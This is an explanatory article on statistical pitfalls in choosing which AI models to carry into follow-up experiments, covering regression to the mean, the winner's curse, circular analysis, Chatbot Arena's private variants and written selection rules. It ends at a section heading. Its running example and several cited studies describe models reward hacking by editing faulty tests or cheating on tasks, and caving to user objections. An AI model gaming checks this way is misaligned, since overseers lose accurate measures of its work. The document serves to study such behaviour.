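# Choosing which AI models go into a follow-up experiment after seeing the first results

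## Why follow-up experiments are run on only some of the models

Researchers who study how AI models behave, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, often work in two rounds. They first test every model they can get for some behaviour, such as cheating on a programming task or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then try to change the behaviour, usually in fewer models. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) screened fourteen models for cheating on coding problems with faulty tests. Only the eight that cleared a threshold of 8% cheating went on to the main experiment.

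A run is one attempt by one model at one task, and the researcher records whether or not the model showed the behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may cheat in one run and work honestly in the next. The baseline rate is the share of runs in which a model shows the behaviour when nothing has been done to change it. An intervention is a deliberate change to the prompt, the setting, the training or the model's internals, made so that the researcher can measure its effect on that share. An intervention matrix (not an established term) is a grid with a row for each model, a column for each intervention and a control column with no intervention. Each cell is one model under one condition, run a fixed number of times. Gomez's matrix had eight rows, five columns and 45 runs per cell, for a total of 1,800 runs.

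Suppose a team gives fourteen models a program to repair, but the accompanying test file contains a mistake, so no honest repair can pass every test. The team is studying whether the models edit the test file. Each model gets 20 runs in the first round, and all fourteen form the candidate pool for the second. In the second round, the team wants to try five interventions: a sentence in the prompt that forbids editing tests, a longer written policy among the project's files, a tool for reporting a broken test, the policy and the tool together, and a reworded task in which the model is asked whether the tests pass instead of being asked to make them pass. With the control, that makes six conditions. The study is invented, and a real team would have to recompute the figures from its own rates, budget and statistical test.

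### Cost and precision

At 50 runs per cell, the full matrix takes 14 × 6 × 50 = 4,200 runs, while four models take 1,200. The team could instead do all 4,200 runs on four models, which would give 175 runs in each of the 24 cells.

| Models | Runs per cell | Total runs | Chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50 | 4,200 | about 60% |
| 4 | 50 | 1,200 | about 60% |
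| 4 | 175 | 4,200 | about 99% |

The saving matters more when each run takes longer. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) describes the time and money needed for one more experimental configuration as "seconds and pennies". If the invented study consisted of short questions with short answers, the saving would be a poor reason to leave out ten models. Agents that work through a code repository can take much longer. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) allowed each run up to 60 steps and 45 minutes. If every run took the full 45 minutes, 4,200 runs would take 3,150 hours of machine time, and 1,200 runs would take 900.

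Precision is the stronger argument for running only some of the models. If an intervention truly halves a model's rate from 40% to 20%, and each of the two cells has 50 runs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 8.9 percentage points. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of roughly 1.96 standard errors, which is 17.5 points. The true difference of 20 points is only slightly above that threshold, so the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, is only about 60%. With 175 runs per cell, the threshold drops to 9.4 points and the test almost never misses the effect.

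*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) does the same calculation for agents whose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Nine runs per agent give 80% power to detect a 2-point improvement, and fifteen give 95%. Yes-or-no outcomes are far noisier. At a rate of 40%, the standard deviation of a single run is 49 points, so the team needs dozens of runs per cell to detect even a large effect. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between two rates with Cohen's *h*, which gives the same difference in points more weight near 0% or 100%. It calculates that detecting *h* = 0.20 with 80% power takes about 393 runs per group. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 40% to 20% (*h* ≈ 0.44) takes about 80, so 50 runs per cell would give less than the customary 80% power. With 175 runs per cell, the team would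 have 80% power to detect even a fall from 40% to 26%.

But this argument holds only if the team wants a separate answer for each model. In the scaffolding study, the pooled comparison, with 1,200 observations on each side, had power above 0.99, while the comparisons for single models had power between 0.42 and 0.80. A team that cares only about the average effect can spread its runs thinly over all fourteen models and lose little. If it wants to know how the effect varies with some property of the model, it needs more models. The same study computed a correlation across six models, got a confidence interval from −0.85 to +0.70, and recommended at least 15 to 20 models for future work. A team that narrows to four models gets more precise results for those four but gives up most of what it could have claimed about models in general.

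### Models with nothing to reduce

Running the follow-up on some models would be a waste on any reasonable budget, because they rarely show the behaviour in the first place. If a model edits the tests in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing no cases in 50 control runs is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Even an intervention that abolished the behaviour would then show no reduction. This is called a floor effect, where the baseline rate is too low for any reduction to be visible. One or two control cases would hardly help. A 2% model averages one case in 50 runs, but with 50 runs on each side, a drop to zero is significant only if the control had at least six cases. This threshold comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, used here two-sided at the 5% level.

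Some real models have rates this low. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often agents exploit loopholes in their tasks, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9%. At GPT-4o's rate, a team would need about 670 control runs to expect six cases. Gomez's threshold of 8% is rather permissive. A model with four cases in 45 baseline runs (8.9%) would pass it, but even a fall to zero in that model alone would give p ≈ 0.12. The threshold was workable because Gomez estimated the main effect over all eight models together, so a model with few cases still added some information.

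Some follow-up questions can only be studied in models that showed the behaviour in the first results. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has cheated once in a series of word games cheats again. They ran this test on three of their five models, because the other two, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, had shown no cheating in that configuration. On the wider benchmark of thirteen games with the same kind of loophole, however, those two models cheated in 12% and 1.8% of trials. The absence of cheating depended on the configuration as well as the model, so a team that drops a model because of a floor effect should say which task produced it.

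*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to test questions instead of models. The researchers first select the questions on which a model already shows the behaviour being studied. They then edit its training documents, retrain it and check whether the behaviour changes. For example, if the model never learned that Paris is the capital of France, removing documents that mention Paris and France can't make it forget that fact.

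An intervention may also need something inside the model to act on. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked in eight models for a pattern of internal activity that goes with caving in to a user's objection, and then tried erasing it. Before collecting data, they required the pattern to separate runs in which the model caved in from runs in which it held firm, with a score of at least 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score also had to be better than shuffled labels would give. No model below 7 billion parameters passed. In Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.778, erasing the pattern cut the rate of reversed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B also passed, but only barely, at 0.710, and erasing the pattern there had no detectable effect. Nor did it have a detectable effect in a small model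 that had failed, which they included as a check.

This reason for leaving models out does not apply when every model shows the behaviour often. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents. It could therefore compare the effect of a cautionary prompt across the models, and the prompt lowered cheating by only 6.2 percentage points.

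### Limits of access

Other models are left out for reasons unrelated to how they behaved. To retrain a model on edited documents, Nadkarni and colleagues need its training data, its saved intermediate versions and the state of the training algorithm at each one, which rules out most commercial models. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), one of the sixteen models was missing from 38 of 450 runs, apparently because its provider was temporarily unstable. Providers also retire models, sometimes between rounds of an experiment. Vaccaro adds that a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, in which case the first-round rate was measured on a system that no longer exists.

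Exclusions of this kind don't favour one result over another, the way choosing models by their first results can. They still limit the conclusion, because an experiment run only on models with public weights supports claims only about such models.

### Choosing on the baseline and choosing on the effect

In exploratory work, researchers look for claims worth testing, and in confirmatory work they test a claim they fixed in advance. The same experiment can contain both. Aamir and Bin Adil restricted their confirmatory claims to the four models named in their preregistration, a dated public plan, and reported the models they added later as exploratory. In the invented study, the first round is exploratory relative to the second because it shows the team where there is something for an intervention to change. Vaccaro accepts and even encourages this use of preliminary runs, provided the plan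 makes clear where piloting ends and testing begins. Yet Vaccaro also lists choosing model providers based on preliminary results among the freedoms that let researchers steer towards a result they want. Whether such a choice is legitimate depends largely on which preliminary results the researchers consult.

If the team picks the four models that edited the tests most often, it is choosing them by their baseline rates. It knows that these models misbehave, but not yet whether the reporting tool helps. If it instead tries the tool on all fourteen models in the first round and keeps the four whose rates fell furthest, it is choosing them by the tool's effect, which is what the second round is meant to measure.

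Gomez's data show how much the choice of models can affect a result. Gomez chose models by their baseline results, which kept in two Gemini models that cheated often and resisted the interventions. With the policy and the reporting tool together, cheating across all eight models fell from 23.6% to 5.3%, and all 19 remaining cases came from those two. If Gomez had kept only the six models in which the combination eliminated cheating, the same data would have shown a fall from 18% to zero, and a strong intervention would have looked perfect.

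Matter's experiment is a milder case. Matter chose GPT-5.6 Luna because Gomez had reported reduced cheating with it, and kept Qwen3.5-Plus from earlier experiments. Luna cheated in all 16 runs without Gomez's policy and reporting tool, and in 5 of 16 with both. Qwen cheated in all 16 runs in each condition. Matter made new runs for every condition, including the control, so any luck in Gomez's results did not affect the new figures for Luna. But because Luna was chosen on the basis of Gomez's result, a reader who wants to know how often such interventions work on models in general should give it less weight than Qwen.

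Choosing models by their baseline rate is safer, but the team has only an estimate of that rate from 20 runs per model. A model that truly edits the tests 40% of the time will show a first-round rate of 25% or less, or of 55% or more, about one time in four. The four models at the top of the list are there partly because they misbehave often and partly because chance raised their counts, and the team can't separate the two causes from the counts alone. If the team runs the chosen models again with no intervention, their rates will tend to be lower, which is regression to the mean. If the team had instead chosen models by the size of the effect and reported that same estimate, the effect would tend to look larger than it is, which is the winner's curse.

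## How choosing on first results inflates apparent effects

The luck that helps a model get chosen doesn't carry over to new runs. The examples below show how much error this can cause in versions of the invented study. They are only illustrations, because they assume a known true rate for each model, which is the rate it would show over unlimited runs.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose all fourteen models have a true rate of editing the tests of 10%, and the team keeps every model that does so in at least 4 of its 20 first-round runs. Each model edits the tests in two of 20 runs on average, but has a 13% chance of doing so in four or more. The team therefore has an 86% chance (1 − 0.867¹⁴) of keeping at least one model, and keeps nearly two on average. The kept models have the same true rate as the dropped ones, but their first-round rate averages 22% because the team kept only models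 with four or more cases.

The team then tries an intervention that does nothing. The kept models edit the tests in about 10% of the new runs, as they would have without it. If the team uses the first round as its baseline, the intervention appears to cut the rate from 22% to 10%. More second-round runs won't fix this, since they only make the 10% estimate more precise.

More first-round runs make lucky passes rarer. If the team keeps the threshold at 20% but gives each model 50 runs, the chance that at least one of the fourteen passes drops from 86% to 29%. With 100 runs, it is about 3%. But a model that does pass by luck will still have a measured rate of at least 20%, so the team would overestimate its true rate just as badly.

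This example is extreme because the models are all the same. When models truly differ, the chosen models' rates fall only part of the way back to the average in new runs. Suppose the true rates average 25% across models, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1). A model that edits the tests in half of its 20 first-round runs will average about 43% in new runs. If it had edited them in half of 100 runs, its expected rate would be 48%.

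Regression to the mean also raises the rates of models at the bottom of the list when they are retested. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives the example of a manipulation that has no overall effect on how often a group of neurons fire. When researchers split the neurons by their earlier activity, the quiet ones appear to become more active and the active ones quieter. The same could happen with models. If all fourteen had a true rate of 40%, the seven with the highest first-round rates might average about 48% and the other seven about 32%. After an intervention that did nothing, both groups would return to about 40%, and the team might wrongly report that it had improved the worst models and made the best ones worse.

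### The winner's curse

When the team chooses models by the size of the effect in a small pilot, the error can be larger than the effect itself.

Suppose the first round includes a pilot of the reporting tool, with 20 control runs and 20 runs with the tool for each of the fourteen models. The tool truly cuts the rate from 50% to 40% in every model. The standard error of each model's estimated effect is √(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20), or 15.7 points. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the largest of the fourteen will on average be 1.70 standard errors too high, the second largest 1.21 and the third largest 0.90. These three average 1.27 standard errors too high, or about 20 points. A team that keeps the three models with the largest estimated effects and reports their pilot results will report an effect of about 30 points, three times the true effect.

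Such a figure can also lead the team to make the second round too small. To detect a fall from 50% to 20% in one model with 80% power, the team needs only about 36 runs per cell. But the true fall is from 50% to 40%, and 36 runs per cell give only about 14% power to detect it. Reaching 80% power would take about 385 runs per cell. The second round would probably show no significant effect, and the team might conclude that the tool doesn't work, even though its effect hasn't changed.

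Keeping only statistically significant results similarly inflates apparent effects, even when there is just one model. Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend that researchers calculate two quantities before trusting a significant result from a small, noisy study: the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign (Type S error) and the factor by which it may overstate the size of the effect (the exaggeration ratio, or Type M error).

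With 50 runs per cell, the estimate for the tool with a true effect of 10 points has a standard error of 9.9 points, so it is significant only if it is at least 19.4 points, nearly twice the true effect. About 17% of such experiments would give a significant result, and the significant estimates would average about 25 points, an exaggeration ratio of 2.5. Only about 1% of the significant results would have the wrong sign. With 385 runs per cell, the significant estimates would average about 11 points, so the exaggeration would nearly disappear.

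The calculation requires a guess at the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin consider the hardest part. They recommend basing the guess on external information. The best result from the team's own pilot is a poor guess because it is likely to be exaggerated already.

### Reusing the first-round runs

A team may run a proper second round and then add the pilot runs to it, since it already has them. Suppose it gives each of the three best models 100 fresh control runs and 100 fresh runs with the tool. On average, the fresh runs show the true effect of 10 points. Pooling them with the pilot gives (20 × 30 + 100 × 10)/120, or about 13 points, which is a third too high. Pooling also lowers the standard error of the average over the three models, but only from 4.0 to 3.7 points, a small gain compared with the 3.3-point bias it adds.

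A larger pilot makes the pilot's own estimate less exaggerated, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. But it doesn't necessarily reduce the bias in the pooled estimate. The table assumes the same true effect of 10 points in every model and the same choice of the best three out of fourteen.

| Pilot runs per cell | Effect in the pilot alone | After pooling with 100 fresh runs per cell | Effect in the fresh runs alone |
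|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points | 13.3 points | 10 points |
| 80 | 20 points | 14.4 points | 10 points |
| 320 | 15 points | 13.8 points | 10 points |

The pilot with 80 runs exaggerates the effect less than the pilot with 20, but it makes up a much larger share of the pooled data. The bias after pooling is greatest when the pilot and the fresh round are the same size. A larger pilot helps the team choose better, but pooling its runs with the fresh ones still biases the estimate.

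Reusing only the control runs from the first round also inflates the apparent effect, even though those runs involved no intervention. In the example where every model had a true rate of 10%, models that passed the threshold had about 4.4 cases on average in their 20 first-round runs. If the team adds these to 50 fresh control runs with the expected five cases, the control rate becomes 13.5%, and an intervention that does nothing appears to prevent more than a quarter of the cases.

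Neuroscientists have studied this problem in brain scans. A scan records activity at around 100,000 small locations, or voxels, and researchers often select some for closer analysis. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use "double dipping" to mean selecting a subset and then analysing it with the same data. An analysis is circular to the extent that its assumptions, including the selection criterion, shape the result.

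In one demonstration, researchers used scans of people judging pictures. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify the type of picture and the judgement the person was making, each with more than 90% accuracy, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Keeping the test runs out of the training did not help, because those runs had already influenced the choice of voxels.

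Selecting the voxels with independent data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of picture fell to about 75% but remained significant. The original finding about the judgement was therefore an artefact, and the one about the type of picture was real but exaggerated. Readers could not have learned this from the inflated figures alone.

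Another demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggests that a team's results can be inflated even if the models it chose really do misbehave. They simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a strict correction for multiple tests, and then used the same data to compare A with B. Although the region was real, noise affected which voxels they included at its edges, favouring those that happened to look more active in A. In 20 of 100 simulations, the comparison found a significant difference between A and B at the 5% level, although there was none.

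The researchers also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since some claims may not have depended on the distorted result and some distortions may have been small. But they pointed out that circularity tends to make results look better, which makes them easier to publish.

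### Choosing which models to report

Even if every run in the second round is new, the team can introduce bias by deciding afterwards which models to report. Four models have 15 non-empty subsets and five interventions have 31, so the team could present its matrix in 465 ways. If all fourteen models had entered the second round, there would be 16,383 subsets of models alone.

Suppose an intervention has no effect on four models that all edit the tests in 40% of runs, and each model gets 50 runs with the intervention and 50 without. The measured differences between intervention and control will scatter around zero with a standard error of 9.8 points. On average, the rate will appear to fall in two of the four models. If the team reports only the models in which it fell, the average reported reduction will be about 8 points. If it reports only the model with the largest reduction, the average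 will be about 10 points.

The risk grows with the number of models and interventions tested. Four models and five interventions give twenty comparisons with a control. If these were independent and no intervention worked, the chance of at least one significant reduction would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The true figure is somewhat lower because the five interventions in each model share a control, which makes their results correlated.

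Researchers can inflate an apparent effect without trying many subsets and picking the best. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a single analysis can have the same problem if its details depend on the data, even when the researchers fixed their hypothesis beforehand and didn't search for a significant result.

Suppose the team predicted that the reporting tool would reduce test editing. Two of its four models have public weights and two are commercial. In the results, the reduction seems concentrated in the models with public weights, so the team thinks of a plausible reason and runs one test, on those two. If the reduction had been in the commercial models, the team would have found a reason for that and tested those instead. When the tool has no effect, each pair has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant reduction, so the team's chance of making a false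 claim is 4.9%, nearly double, even though it runs only one test.

A reader can't detect this by asking how many tests the team ran. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. In 2016 the American Statistical Association said that researchers can't draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses were done and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that a p-value's validity also depends on which analyses the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently. The team in the example would have been willing to test the commercial models, and that affects whether its p-value is valid.

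### When the estimate is unbiased

The team avoids this inflation if it uses the first round only to choose the models, calculates the effect only from independent second-round runs, and reports every model it chose. The second round must include a new control. Each model's estimated effect is then its control rate minus its intervention rate, both from the second round.

The luck that got a model chosen has no connection with the luck in its new runs, which therefore averages out to zero. In symbols, let D₁ be the first-round data, Δᵢ the true effect in model *i*, and Δ̂ᵢ the estimate from the second round. Then

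E[Δ̂ᵢ | D₁] = Δᵢ

for every model the team could choose. The left-hand side is the average estimate over all the ways the second round could turn out, given what happened in the first. Since it equals the true effect for each model, the average over the chosen models is also correct, whatever rule the team used to choose them.

In the regression example, both the fresh control and the useless intervention would show about 10%. In the winner's curse example, the three best models would show an average reduction of 10 points in the second round, even though the team chose them based on a reduction of 30 points. A single experiment can still give a result above or below these figures.

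The new runs must generate new answers. If the team's software saves answers and returns them when it receives the same prompt again, some second-round results may be copies of first-round ones, with the same chance errors.

The estimate is also unbiased only for the chosen models. Suppose the reporting tool truly cuts the rate by 20 points in seven of the fourteen models and does nothing in the others. If the three chosen models all come from those seven, fresh runs will correctly show an average effect of 20 points, but the average across all fourteen is 10.

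Choosing by baseline rate can create a similar gap. An intervention that halves every model's rate would prevent 20 cases per 100 runs in a model that starts at 40%, but only 5 in one that starts at 10%. A team that chose the models with the highest baseline rates would correctly measure a large percentage-point reduction in those models, but it couldn't expect the same reduction in the others. More runs would not close either gap, because the chosen models truly differ from the rest.

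Using new data is the simplest way to avoid bias, but it isn't always necessary. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) criticises the general claim that researchers may use data only once to test a hypothesis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had already set a narrower rule that researchers can use the same data for selection and analysis if, when there is no real effect, the result is statistically independent of the selection.

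For example, the team could choose models by the average of their control and intervention rates in a pilot, then use the same pilot to estimate the difference between those rates. If the intervention does nothing and both cells have the same number of runs, luck in either cell is equally likely to get a model chosen, so the estimated difference will be zero on average.

But suppose each model had 40 control runs and only 10 intervention runs. The intervention rate is noisier, so a model is more likely to be near the top because its intervention runs happened to go badly. The useless intervention will then seem to make the chosen models worse. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the equivalent example for brain scans and recommend using separate data unless researchers can show the selection and the result are independent.

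### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Researchers and the operators of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, have publicly disagreed about how large this kind of bias is in practice. Users of the leaderboard see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates competitors' strength from their match results.

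Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million of these matches, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers could test several unreleased variants privately and then publish only the best one's score. To count the variants, they collected about 5,800 matches between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models who they were. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for vision models.

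The paper proves that if several scores have the same expected value and contain any noise, the highest one is biased upwards, meaning its expected value is greater than that of any single score. The proof doesn't show how large the bias is, so the researchers used a simulation, in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants, so these figures deserve some caution.

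Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

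Arena, the operator, rejected much of the analysis. It said the paper's original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the gain. (The revised paper describes a simulation that generates matches and estimates scores with the Bradley-Terry model.) Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and Arena said this gain would shrink towards zero as users cast new votes. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was within the expected noise.

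That last point is correct, but the scores of identical copies can differ only by noise, and a provider that publishes the higher one still benefits from that noise. The reported intervals are about 21 points on either side, which implies a standard error of roughly 11 points for each copy. With that much noise, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. Arena's gain of 11 points from 50 variants would correspond to a standard error of about 5 points. Much of the disagreement about the size of the effect is therefore about how many votes each variant has when the provider chooses.

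The two sides also disagree about what should count as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, distinguishes finding a truly better variant from picking one that got a lucky score, and treats the first as part of a benchmark's job. According to The Decoder, the operators defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the variant that users prefer. The 38-point gap between the two variants of Aya-Vision-32B is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it may well reflect a real difference in quality. A provider that released the better variant would deserve that part of the gain, and scoring it on fresh votes would keep that part while removing the part due to luck.

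But fresh votes remove the luck completely only if the score leaves out the votes that influenced the choice. Arena said that if more than ten models had gone through private testing in parallel, it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. If the score also includes 2,000 votes from before the choice, about half the original bias remains after those fresh votes, for the same reason as in the pooled pilot.

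Singh and colleagues instead recommended that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would not remove the inflation in the highest one, but readers would know how many variants the provider had tested.

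## Writing the selection rule

If the team measures effects only in fresh runs, its estimates for the chosen models are unbiased whatever rule it used to choose them. But the rule determines which models those estimates describe, and a vague rule lets the team choose the models after seeing the counts.

According to *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures*, which follows Wicherts and colleagues, a good preregistration is specific (it includes every step), precise (each step has only one reading) and exhaustive (it leaves no room for other steps). The rule "models that often edit the tests" can be read in many ways. Changing "often" to "in at least 5 of 20 runs" leaves only one reading, but the rule still doesn't cover a model that completed only 18 runs. A simple way to check the rule is to give it and the first-round records to someone outside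 the team and see whether they select the same models.

The selection rule in *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) would pass this check. The study compared two systems for managing a model's memory in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. It used only games in which each system's published run had cost at most $60, the published scores differed by at least 20 points, and the weaker system's run had ended normally. Anyone with the published results would get the same four games. Lencevicius points out that the rule also limits the study's claim, because it keeps only games in which the stronger system was already known to help.

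Software can enforce the list that the rule produces. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), an AI agent ran the experiment and read the models from a locked file. The run stopped if the number of models differed from the number in the design. A chat instruction to add a model counted only as a proposed amendment, which needed a new signature.

### Kinds of rule

Suppose the first round of the invented study gave the following counts. Letters A to N stand for the models and P to V for their developers.

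| Developer | Runs with edited tests, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| P | A 17, B 11, D 7 |
| Q | C 9, F 5 |
| R | E 7, H 4 |
| S | G 5, J 2 |
| T | I 3, K 0 |
| U | L 0, M 0 |
| V | N 0 |

Different rules would choose different models from these counts.

| Rule | Models chosen |
|---|---|
| At least 5 of 20 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
| From 5 to 15 of 20 | B, C, D, E, F, G |
| The four highest counts | A, B, C, and either D or E |
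| Lower confidence limit above 20% | A, B, C |
| At least 5 of 20, highest count from each developer | A, C, E, G |
| Four drawn at random from those with at least 5 of 20 | any of 35 possible lists |

A minimum baseline rate suits the claim that an intervention works in models that show the behaviour fairly often. The threshold should depend on how many runs the second round can include. With a true rate of 25% and 50 runs per cell, the team would almost certainly detect an intervention that abolished the behaviour, but would have only about a 37% chance of detecting one that halved it. The team can't fix its budget beforehand under this rule, because it doesn't know how many models will pass. The easiest way to game the rule is to set the threshold after seeing the counts. A team that would rather not include F and G can raise the minimum to 6 of 20 and defend 30% as a round number. *A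 call for preregistration of in vitro research* lists exclusion criteria based on the results and adding more replicates among the things preregistration can prevent. Here, adding replicates would mean giving H a few extra runs in the hope that it passes.

A band adds an upper limit, which makes sense if an intervention might make the behaviour worse, since a model that already edits the tests every time cannot get worse. It makes less sense if the team cares only about reductions, because it excludes the models that misbehave most. In Matter's experiment both models cheated in all 16 control runs, so a limit of 15 in 20 would have excluded Luna, in which the intervention worked. A team could also manipulate the results by setting the limit just below the rate of a model that it expects to resist the interventions.

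Bands can favour one direction of effect even when nobody is gaming them. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity. Pinto compared the strength needed in chat with the strength needed when the same model worked as an agent, and admitted a comparison only if both strengths fell below the point where the measurement stopped being reliable. In all five admitted cases that Pinto checked, this left less room to observe an increase than a decrease, so Pinto does not take the single increase among the five as evidence that increases are rare.

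Taking the top four models fixes the size of the second round and suits a claim about the worst offenders in the pool. However, it always selects four models, even if none in the pool misbehaves much. It is also sensitive to luck. A model with a true rate of 30% will get a higher count than one with a true rate of 40% about one time in five, and will tie with it about one time in ten. The obvious way to manipulate this rule is to change the pool. If the team finds a reason to disqualify A, D and E both get in. The team could also choose "top three" or "top five" after seeing where an inconvenient model ranks.

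A lower confidence limit takes account of the number of runs. If the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is above 20%, the team has fairly good evidence that the model's true rate is above 20%, which is the claim the rule is meant to support. The rule excludes many models when runs are few, because a model needs 8 cases in 20 runs (40%) to pass, but only 28 in 100 (28%). The rule must require the same number of runs for every model, or the team could help a favourite by testing it more. It must also name the method for calculating the interval. For 5 cases in 20 runs, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is 11.2% by Wilson's method and 8.7% by the exact method, so with a 10% threshold the model would pass by the first method and fail by the second.

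Taking one model per developer helps when the team wants to claim that an effect isn't peculiar to one company's training, because models from the same company can behave alike. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, ranked fourteen models from six developers by how well they acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. The top four were all Claude models, so a follow-up on those four would have covered only one developer. The drawback of taking one model per developer is that the team drops B, which edits the tests in over half its runs, and keeps G, which does so in a quarter. The rule needs a definition of "developer", because some models have two. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, tested a Qwen model that another group had retrained on data about the biology of ageing. The rule must also specify which model represents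 each developer, or the team can pick the one most likely to respond.

A random draw gives every eligible model the same chance of selection, so the team can use the second round to estimate the average effect across all of them. With four places for seven models, the draw will leave out A, the model with the worst first-round results, 43% of the time. A team that wanted to exclude A could draw again, and three draws would give it an 81% chance of at least one list without A. The rule should therefore fix the source of the random numbers before the first round and allow only one draw.

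Any of these lists may benefit from including some models that did not show the behaviour. They can show whether an intervention causes the problem in models that didn't have it, and whether the selection rule separates models in a way that matters. To check their rule, Aamir and Bin Adil included a model that had failed their screen. However, these models use up runs that can hardly show a reduction, and a count of 0 in 20 doesn't prove that a model never edits the tests, since its true rate could be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% limit). The team should draw these models at random too, because picking the ones it considers safest may make the interventions look more harmless than they are.

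### Testing the rule on assumed rates

Before the first round, the team can assume a true rate for a model and calculate how often that model would pass.

| True rate | Passes "at least 5 of 20" | Passes "at least 25 of 100" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | about 0% |
| 20% | 37% | 13% |
| 25% | 59% | 54% |
| 30% | 76% | 89% |
| 40% | 95% | almost 100% |

Both rules require an observed rate of 25%, but the rule based on 100 runs sorts models much more accurately. With 20 runs, the rule would select more than a third of models with a true rate of 20% and leave out almost a quarter of those with a true rate of 30%. With 100 runs, each error rate falls to a little more than one in ten.

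More runs narrow the range of true rates for which the outcome is doubtful. If "doubtful" means a chance of passing between 10% and 90%, the range is 13% to 36% with 20 runs and 19% to 30% with 100. Moving the threshold only moves the range. A model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold still passes slightly more than half the time with either number of runs. The team should therefore describe its chosen models as "models that edited the tests in at least 5 of 20 first-round runs", not as models that do so at least a quarter of the time.

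Giving all fourteen models 80 more runs would take 1,120 runs, many of them on models whose selection or rejection is hardly in doubt. The rule could instead admit models with 8 or more cases in their first 20 runs, reject those with 2 or fewer, and give only the rest 80 more. Those models would need at least 25 cases across all 100 runs to be admitted. A model with a true rate of 20% would pass 14% of the time and one with a true rate of 30% would pass 87% of the time, nearly the same as if every model had 100 runs. With the invented counts, only D, E, F, G, H and I would need the extra runs, 480 in total. The team must write this step down beforehand, because deciding on extra runs after seeing the first results would just be a way to give H another chance.

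The team should also test the rule on a whole pool. Suppose the true rates are spread as in the earlier example, with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, about seven of fourteen models would pass "at least 5 of 20", and there would be about a 3% chance that fewer than four passed. About one in ten of those that passed would have a true rate below 20%. If the team took the top four instead, the fourth and fifth models would have the same count about 39% of the time, so a rule without a tie-break would often fail to produce a list. These figures depend on the assumed spread, so the team should try a few other spreads, including one in which almost no model edits the tests.

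If a script applies the rule, the team can test it with made-up counts that trigger each outcome once. Pinto checked 299 registered decision rules against the project's code and found two, both in a finished study, for which the code could produce neither outcome. Another registered rule admitted a model family only if steering changed its behaviour by at least 25 points and did better than random patterns of the same size. The code never ran the comparison with random patterns, and Pinto removed one case after applying it later.

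### Cases the rule must settle in advance

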